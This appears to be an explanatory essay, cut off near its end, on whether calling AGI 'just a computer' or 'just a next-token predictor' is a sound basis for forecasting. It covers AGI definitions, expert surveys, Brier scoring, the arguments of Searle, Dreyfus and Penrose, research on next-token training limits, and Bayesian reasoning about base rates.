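# "AGI is just a computer": whether the dismissal is a sound basis for forecasting, and how expert predictions about AI have fared

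## What the dismissal says and how a forecast is judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and whether present methods can produce it at all. A common reply is that such a system would still be just a computer, or just a program. People usually say this to settle the matter, concluding, for example, that human-level AI is a fantasy or that nobody needs to fear it. Whether it settles anything depends on what they infer from it and on how past forecasts about AI have turned out.

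Most versions of the reply concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "Just a next-token predictor" is a more technical version of "just a computer", and it refers to how developers first train these models. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After the model has trained on a very large amount of text, developers train it again to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

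In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says people tell him that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, justa function approximator (a formula whose adjustable numbers fit a set of examples), justa gigantic autocomplete, or justa stochastic parrot. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by their statistics, with no grasp of meaning. Aaronson calls this way of talking the religion of "Justaism", and he objects when people conclude from it that AI displacing humanity is science fiction, or a cynical distraction from the harms AI does now.

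The remark takes many forms. In *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!* (2024), Aaronson recounts that after he gave an interview about AI, YouTube commenters called him too dense to see that "an AI is just a program". Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models understand nothing and write by statistically guessing the next word. Kelsey Piper, who quotes him in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), adds the phrases "word guessing program" and "spicy autocomplete". The essay *Against LLM reductionism* lists pattern matching, rephrasing of material from the web, and retrieval from a massive look-up table. In show notes on Play Podcasts, a host named Vaden adopts Aaronson's label with good humour and defends "the church of just-ism", the belief that AI is just a tool.

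These remarks make different claims, and nobody has written them up as one theory. "Just a computer" is about what the system is made of, "next-token predictor" is about how developers trained it, and "just a tool" is about who decides what it does. "A look-up table" is about how the model works internally, which researchers could test by looking inside it. That claim could be false while the others are true, so an objection that refutes one remark may not refute the rest.

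Many sceptics use none of them. Hyman Rosen, a commenter on Aaronson's post, accepts that digital computers could in principle do what brains do but doubts that language models will. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, declines to call today's systems stochastic parrots or fancy autocomplete, but he doubts the speed and scale of the changes that others expect.

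### Four conclusions from one remark

People use the remark to support at least four conclusions: that AI will lack some ability that people have, that it will not matter much, that it will not be dangerous, and that it has no mind. These conclusions are easy to confuse. Harper's essay is largely about understanding and feeling, yet according to Piper he promotes it as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. He moves from a claim about minds to a forecast about the labour market without an argument about what the systems can do at work.

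Aaronson argues that these are different kinds of question. Events can settle the empirical ones, such as whether AI will match people at every task, take over civilisation or threaten human existence. Whether it will "truly think" or only appear to think is a philosophical question, and he holds that a person could answer yes to all the empirical questions and no to the philosophical one, or the reverse. When someone on his blog said that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, he replied that in that case it won't change civilisation, it will "only seem-to-change it". The joke works because a lost job or a new medicine is the same event whether or not the machine understood what it was doing.

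Some prominent people hold mixed positions. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm a16z, rejected the idea that AI has a mind or is dangerous. He wrote that it is "math – code – computers", has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also called it quite possibly the most important thing civilisation has ever created. CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, says AI has no feelings but thinks that trying to develop AI consciousness would be "catastrophic" for humanity. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said in July 2026 that talk of the end of humanity is "complete nonsense". None of his remarks quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) relies on AI being a computer, so refuting Justaism would not affect his position.

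Andreessen argues that AI is not alive, so it wants nothing and therefore will not decide to kill anyone. People more often make the dismissal without such an argument. His argument depends on the premise that only living things pursue goals, and a heat-seeking missile is a difficult case for that premise because it chases its target without wanting anything. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion rules out only harm that the AI itself initiates. Rosen had said that he feared no AI attack except one that humans launched deliberately. Aaronson answered that this exception is already serious, since bad people with a powerful enough AI could do enormous damage whether or not the AI has goals.

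Some philosophers hold that inferring that a system lacks an ability from its low-level workings is a logical error, called the redescription fallacy. How the forecasts fared has to be checked against the record, using fixed definitions.

### What counts as human-level

People often move the goalposts for AI. In Aaronson's account, they saw chess as the summit of human insight until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Then it was Go, until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and after that they pointed to the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as AGI. Researchers who survey experts about AGI do this, but they don't all use the same definition.

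A questionnaire from the early 2010s, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used a fairly low standard, under which a machine must be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) raised the standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept that wording. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and consider only whether such machines are feasible.

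The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts and forecasters every month, defined AGI differently in the spring of 2026. Its definition, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), leaves out physical work and allows the machine to be expensive.

| | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
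| Work covered | Every task, so physical work too | Non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful tasks |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of equivalent human labour |
| Availability | Feasible, even if nobody has adopted it | Commercially available |

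Suppose a company sells a system that outperforms the best professionals in every desk job, costs three times as much as they do, and cannot do physical work such as repairing a tap. It is AGI by the Institute's definition but falls well short of the every-task standard. A laboratory prototype that did every task cheaply, including physical ones, would meet the every-task standard, but would not meet the Institute's definition until someone put it on the market. A forecaster who expects slow progress in robotics therefore has good reason to give a late date under the every-task wording, but that reason is irrelevant to the Institute's question. A footnote in the Institute's own post describes AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on nearly all non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of skill with no limit on cost.

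All these definitions concern performance. Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* quotes another such definition from a Nature article, which defines general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. A calculator does not meet this definition because it lacks breadth. The Tech Policy Press article objects that evidence of capable behaviour is not a useful gauge if it leaves out whether the system knows itself. That may be a fair objection to a theory of intelligence, but it is less useful to a forecaster, because there is no agreed test for self-knowledge in a machine and a forecast that nobody can check has little value.

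### Scoring a forecast

Resolving a forecasting question means applying a rule, written in advance, to the outcome. Some questions resolve on a public fact, such as whether an AI system reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad by a given year. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question resolves on opinion. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question's definition of AGI covers only performance, price and availability, but a panellist who thinks that no mere program could be intelligent might still vote no.

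Surveys usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so a few extreme answers have little effect on it. When the forecast is a date, each person's answer also has a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it comes, a median year of 2050. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, which is a weaker claim than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

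Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because even an event with a 2% chance should happen about once in fifty tries. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

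The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For each question, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% to everything. (Some authors use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so scores from different studies need a check before comparison.)

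Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with strong records put the chance of an AI system winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%. It happened in July 2025. With their figure rounded to 2%, their score on that question is (0.02 − 1)², or about 0.96, which is close to the worst possible. A forecaster who had said 25% would also have thought the event unlikely, but would have scored (0.25 − 1)², or about 0.56.

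If no AI had won gold, the 2% forecaster would have scored 0.0004 and the 25% forecaster 0.0625, so the first would have done slightly better. Over many such questions, always saying 2% does better than always saying 25% only if fewer than about 13.5% of the events occur. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Shading a forecast down to look sober or up to look visionary therefore worsens the expected score.

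One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster. Several bad scores on AI questions are stronger evidence, but not as strong as if the scores were independent, because a single mistake about the general pace of progress can worsen all of them.

"It's just a computer" can't be given a Brier score, because it contains neither a probability nor a date. Many warnings about AI can't be scored either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Axios reported. That gives a date but no probability, since "could" is compatible with both 1% and 90%. In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen asked people who warn of such outcomes what their testable hypothesis was. That is the right question, but his own assurance that AI will never develop a mind of its own is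 no more testable than their warnings.

### Experts and superforecasters

A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the subject of a forecast. For AI forecasts, it is often unclear who that is. On whether software will read X-rays better than a radiologist, a radiologist and a machine-learning researcher each have only part of the relevant knowledge. Survey teams have mostly asked people who publish AI research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* is based on 352 responses from the 1,634 authors contacted, and the combined forecast for the every-task standard in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is based on 1,714 answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also counts industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as experts. All these people qualify because of their knowledge or work, and they may or may not be good at forecasting.

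The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Each year the project gave the title to roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, few of whom had professional knowledge of the questions. The questions were mostly geopolitical, and most resolved within about a year, so the volunteers saw their mistakes quickly and could correct for them. Forecasters can't get such quick feedback on whether AGI will arrive before 2100, so evidence about who forecasts AI well has to come from narrower questions that have already resolved.

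## Does being "only a program" limit what AI can do?

People who make the "just a computer" argument usually leave most of it unstated. In full it runs:

1. An AGI would be a program running on a computer.
2. A program only follows rules, shuffles symbols or predicts tokens.
3. Nothing that only does this can do task Y.
4. Therefore no AGI will do Y.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Almost nobody disputes premise 1, and premise 2 fairly describes what happens at a low level. The argument depends on premise 3, which the other two don't support. If Y is "translate a news report into French", premise 3 is false, because programs already do that. If Y is "feel pain", premise 3 may be true, but then the conclusion doesn't forecast what AI will get done. A forecaster needs a task that programs can't yet do and a reason why following rules or predicting tokens will never be enough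 for it.

This gap is easy to miss because "only" has a different meaning in each premise. In premise 2 it means that nothing else happens at the lowest level, but in premise 3 it has to mean that no number or arrangement of such steps can produce anything more. People who accept the weaker first meaning are often taken to have accepted the stronger second one.

### Lovelace, Searle and Dreyfus

Ada Lovelace published an early version of the argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. (In the same notes she warned that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then, in reaction, to undervalue it.)

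Alan Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because a person can know a set of rules without having worked out everything that follows from them. He also suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, and he expected its teacher to know little of what went on inside. Developers now make language models in roughly this way. They write the training procedure, but not the rules by which the trained model translates a sentence or finds a bug, and they mostly don't know what those rules are. The program still follows instructions at every step, but its skills are no longer limited to those that somebody knew how to write down.

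The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for a mind. In his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes of the characters and passes back the characters the book prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He has everything that a computer running the same program would have, so Searle concludes that a program by itself does not produce understanding. Critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese and that the man is only one part of it.

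A forecaster can leave that dispute open. Searle may be right that a program can't understand Chinese, but he assumes that the room answers perfectly, so his argument can't show that a program would fail to answer a client's letters in Chinese.

Hubert Dreyfus, also a philosopher, did argue that programs would perform badly. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, he attacked the AI of his day, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for the machine to apply. He argued that human skill rests on bodily practice and a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as a complete set of rules. Much of that research did stall, partly because common sense was so hard to write down. But his argument gave a reason to doubt one method, and neural networks use another. Training adjusts the numbers in a network using examples,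 so it can pick up skills that nobody has put into rules. Dreyfus was later more sympathetic to such networks, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

### The redescription fallacy

The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) named the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. It is the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because its operations can be described in simpler, less flattering terms. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, since it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, since it is a set of cells firing.

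Pointing out the fallacy does not show that the system has the ability. Low-level facts do sometimes set limits. A pianist can't make a note swell after striking it because the hammer has already left the string. That explanation works because it connects a particular mechanism to a particular failure. Millière and Buckner accept such arguments, but they ask for evidence that the kind of system described could not carry out the process in question.

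Millière and Buckner's example of a mechanism that would matter is the look-up table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that stored a good reply to every possible question in advance. Its conversation would match an adult's, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner treat "language models are Blockheads" as a hypothesis to test, and they grant that some evidence supports it, since neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no pattern to learn.

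One test uses SCAN, a set of artificial commands in which "jump twice" stands for the action sequence JUMP JUMP. Researchers train a network on some combinations of words and test it on others. A look-up table would fail on the new combinations, and early networks failed on many of them. Later networks built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reached good to perfect accuracy after researchers adjusted the design or the training examples. Researchers used artificial data because they could seldom rule out that a large commercial model had seen a given pattern before. The results therefore show what this kind of network can learn, but not how much a particular chatbot has memorised.

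### "Just a next-token predictor"

Calling a language model "just a number cruncher" is as accurate as calling it "just a next-token predictor". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why people choose the second description. The natural answer is that developers optimise the numbers for predicting tokens, which makes prediction the system's function, although a thing's function can change when its makers adapt it to a new use. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until its makers began selling it as a toy and added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem never to have reworked the basic formula for lubrication, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

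This reply is sound about what to call the systems, but it matters less to a forecast. WD-40 loosens a stiff hinge whatever its official function, and a model trained only to predict the next token might still write working code.

Their other argument is more useful. Suppose one model learns to answer questions about baseball and another learns to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so "it predicts tokens" can't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg. An explanation has to describe the associations that each model has learned. Grzankowski and his co-authors compare the slogan to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treats evolution as competition between individual genes and has trouble explaining how genes work together in a genome or a growing body. Because the slogan fits both models equally well, it can't help a forecaster predict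 which tasks either of them will manage.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has been quoted as an explicit proponent of the "just next-token" view because he wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, since all it does is predict sequences. In a reply, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects this reductionist reading, regrets his wording and says he did not intend to support views that play down what the systems can do. He had been discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate. A bare model is a passive function that takes in text and returns probabilities. Developers make a chatbot by adding software that repeatedly samples from the model, and they can then add a camera, web access or a robot body. Shanahan thinks "belief" fits better with each addition. For example, a robot can check whether a pot is full of water, which a simple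 chatbot can't do.

A broader version of the argument holds that because a model is trained to predict tokens, there is no need to say that it reasons. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better. Often they don't compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a token prediction and a small exercise in logic. A model may have learned the logic or only the phrase, and we can't tell which from the training task. They do name a case where training undercuts the evidence, but it concerns consciousness rather than the ability to do work. A model that has read many descriptions of feelings will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything.

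Failures on particular tasks are better evidence of AI's limits. If a model solves a problem and then fails on a slight variation, its first success may have come from memory. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave that answer when the user changed the riddle so that the mother died instead. But *Deflating Deflationism* urges care with isolated failures, because people make similar slips. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Other failures may come from how models receive text. They have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", which they may receive as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters.

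The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds some truth in each of the common slogans. Four of them are deflationary:

| Slogan | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Just autocomplete | Developers first train models to predict the next token | Later training, and the tools and software around the model |
| The average of the internet | Models learn which continuations are probable | Prompts, settings and searches that bring out improbable ones |
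| Just memorised text | Models reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| No understanding at all | Models have no body and do not keep learning during use | They use information appropriately across many tasks |

Lin says that current systems lack human-like understanding, but objects to treating one fact about a system as the whole of it. For example, one team connected a language model to US government genetics databases, and the combination scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The predictor was the same, but the system could now look things up. When software carries out a model's output as a command and feeds back the result, predicting the next token amounts to choosing the next action. A predictor connected to tools in this way can already act, so Grzankowski, Downes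 and Forber concede too much when they write that if the systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could pose an existential threat.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Some critics go beyond the slogans by naming a limit and giving a reason for it. The physicist Roger Penrose did so in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), developing an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had published in 1961. The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system F (a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer could check) that is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a statement G that is true but that F can't prove.

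Suppose that some program captured everything a mathematician can prove. It would correspond to a system F with its own statement G. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that G is true, although F can't prove it. He concludes that no program can capture everything a mathematician can prove.

The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and standard systems can prove that conditional themselves. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Nobody could check that for a system complicated enough to describe a mathematician's brain, and real mathematicians contradict themselves now and then. Turing had made a related objection in 1950, when he wrote that the theorem limits any particular machine but that nobody had proved the human intellect is free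 of such limits.

Even if Penrose were right about human insight, a program could in principle prove nearly every theorem that mathematicians publish. These theorems follow from the standard axioms of set theory, and a program that worked through all possible proofs from those axioms would eventually reach each one. The practical difficulty is finding a proof in a reasonable time, which Gödel's theorem does not cover.

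### Intractability

Complexity theory does deal with time, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use it in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to argue that machine learning will not produce human-like or human-level AI in the next few decades. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, but argue that finding the right program by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

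They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, within some maximum size, that meets a very low standard:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of their length n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

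The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver is given labelled examples and must say whether some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, with a guarantee that one of the two is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, she would know that the labels were predictable, and repeated failure would suggest that they were not. She would then have a fast way to solve the puzzle. But the puzzle is NP-hard, and the standard assumption is that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, so her fast learning method can't exist.

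*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof is flawed because it covers too many sources of examples. The informal argument is about human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any source that a computer can efficiently sample, including cryptographic functions designed to defeat learning. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences. A method could exploit this structure and succeed on human behaviour while failing on cryptographic functions.

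Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, the same steps would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, although machines learned to do so years ago. The steps would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that behaviour fitting that definition is hard to learn, and nobody has done either.

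An older theorem shows how easily worst-case results mislead forecasters. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete, and so intractable if P ≠ NP, to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. Developers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that the theorem is about the hardest cases and does not make the cases that arise in practice hard. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that training will find suitable settings for a network just because they exist.

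Van Rooij and colleagues expect rigorous tests to keep exposing AI systems as "decoys", and they say that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Without the theorem, this is an empirical prediction. It is also a prediction about how closely AI resembles people, and forecasters' definitions of AGI do not require that resemblance. A program that did accounting better than any accountant would count towards AGI even if it never made an accountant's typical mistakes.

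### A task on which next-token training fails

The most concrete result on the deflationary side comes from an experiment. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) separates two complaints that people often run together. The first is that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. That is true, but a system that checks its work and backtracks can repair errors, so the calculation sets no firm limit. The experiment tests the second complaint, that next-token training may fail to teach the right skill in the first place.

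The test uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a centre. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of all the links, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The only real decision is which arm to take, and this is easy to work out by tracing the links backwards from the goal.

During training, however, the model is given the correct path up to each point and has to predict the next step. Given the previous point on an arm, it can find the next one by looking up a single link, without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The cheat works for every step except the first, so the model has to learn the whole backward search from a single token per example. It fails to do so, and with five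 arms it picks the right one about a fifth of the time, which is no better than guessing. Transformers failed in this way, including one already trained on general language, and so did a different design called Mamba. They failed on new graphs of the same shape as their training graphs, even after 200,000 examples.

The failure depends on the training method. Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when the researchers had them write the path backwards, from goal to centre. When the researchers hid the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict all the steps from the graph alone, it learned to solve some of the easier graphs. The networks could therefore represent the solution, but they had not learned it through ordinary next-token training.

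Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected, but did not test, that the same problem would affect richer tasks such as writing a story, where the author has to know the ending before writing the beginning. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) calls that extension unfounded, or at least extremely limited. Frydenlund confirmed that ordinary training fails even on graphs with nine points, then found that several small changes, such as masking some of the earlier steps during training, made the task learnable with standard methods. These changes helped less as the graphs grew, so they did not fully solve the task.

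Other results also tie the failure to particular conditions. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), models memorised one fixed graph of up to 50,000 points instead of reading a new graph each time. After training on three quarters of its paths, they predicted the unseen ones with up to 100% accuracy. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduces the original failure and reports that training a model to predict several tokens at once overcomes it. On a tree-shaped task where the cheat is unavailable, ordinary next-token training also begins to teach planning, although the multi-token method still does better.

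Language models may well still have some weakness in looking ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's upcoming words could be read from its internal state while it worked through problems step by step. For the next two tokens, the right one was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Further ahead, the study found much foresight only in tasks with a regular pattern. But a model that writes out its reasoning can also plan in writing, so a limited ability to plan internally does not by itself limit the length of the problems it can solve.

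This research comes closer than any slogan to supporting premise 3, because it identifies a task, a mechanism and a measured failure. But it supports the premise for only one training method, and a network trained to predict several tokens at once is still just a program.

### The brain as proof of possibility

The usual counter-argument is that people already do the tasks in question and people are physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set out a strong form of it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* before rejecting it. In this version, the brain is a finite physical system whose state changes according to physical laws. According to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal quantum computer could simulate any such system to any desired precision. So nothing in principle stops a machine from doing whatever a brain does.

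Each step has opponents. Dualists deny that the physical brain alone accounts for the mind. Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but thinks it relies on a quantum process that no computer can simulate. No experiment has established that it does. Searle held that brains are machines that think, but he denied that simulating one would produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nobody wet. His comparison matters less for forecasting because much of the work in question produces information, and a simulated accountant's totals are as usable as a real one's.

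Landgrebe and Smith, who are themselves materialists, object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. That is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle. But engineers don't have to copy a brain to match what it does, and today's language models did not come from simulating one.

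Landgrebe and Smith intend their broader argument to cover those models too. Computers run mathematical models, they argue, and nobody can adequately model a complex system such as a person in a changing environment, because such systems are non-ergodic. This means that averages over many cases can mislead about how a single case unfolds over time. In an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but a typical player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Machine learning relies on new cases resembling the training data, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that in human affairs they never resemble it closely enough.

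Shifting conditions do make trained systems less reliable. But Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds well to such conditions without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If so, at least one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world without a complete mathematical model of it, and they give no independent reason why a trained network could not do the same. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Networks have already handled new combinations of SCAN commands, which contradicts this prediction if it is taken literally.

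The physical argument still helps a forecaster less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they are right that knowing something is possible doesn't tell us when it will happen. The brain shows that a few pounds of matter running on about 20 watts can produce human intelligence. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to a human brain, and there is no agreed way to estimate from that how long engineers will need.

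## What the dismissal adds to a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and then hears that it would be just a computer. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much to change the estimate. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

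new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that AGI arrives by 2036, and the evidence is that AI systems are computers running programs. They will be computers whether or not AGI arrives by then, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 9, and the forecast stays at 10%.

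Deep Blue was a computer, and so were the machines running the rule-based programs that Dreyfus criticised, which never acquired common sense. A forecaster who lowered the probability of success for every AI project because it ran on a computer would have lowered it equally for the successes and the failures.

Evidence changes a forecast when its probability depends on whether the predicted event will happen. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and that models keep failing for four generations at a task people find easy. If the chance of seeing such a stubborn failure now is 30% if AGI will arrive by then and 60% if it won't, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, the odds become 1 to 18, and the forecast falls to about 5%. Had the failure gone away, the ratio would have been 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and the forecast would have risen to about 16%. A test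 can lower a forecast only if some other result would have raised it. "It's a computer" can't lower the forecast, because nobody in this debate expects AGI to be anything else.

The likelihood ratio for a real failure is harder to estimate. The star-graph failure is better evidence than an anecdote about one chatbot. But it depends on the training method, so someone who expects AGI within ten years has little reason to be surprised by it, and its ratio is probably only a little below 1. A sceptic also can't multiply the ratios for ten such failures, because one underlying weakness may explain them all.

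### Possibility without a date

Some alarmed observers make the opposite argument, which has the same defect, that AGI is coming because the brain is a computer too. The brain was the same kind of thing in 1956 as it is now, and it will be the same whether engineers match it in 2030 or in 2300. The argument therefore also has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about whether AGI will come early or late.

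The brain is evidence about whether AGI is possible, but it can change a forecast only by a limited amount. Suppose the forecaster's 10% combines an 80% chance that some program could do the work with a 12.5% chance that, if so, somebody builds it by 2036. If the brain makes them certain that such a program is possible, their forecast rises only to 12.5%. A proof that no program could do the work would have a larger effect, lowering the forecast to zero. But "just a computer" is not that proof, and a forecaster who has already allowed a 20% chance of impossibility shouldn't lower the forecast again because of the phrase.

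### Seventy years without AGI

The dismissal makes most sense as shorthand for a low base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Someone who says it may mean that researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s and delivered only better computers. The record partly supports this. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually treated as the start of AI as a field, proposed to work from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Herbert Simon, who took part, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

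The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to turn such a record into a probability, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, his rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before any evidence, all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After N years without success, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(N + 2). The 2 has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one a success and one a failure.

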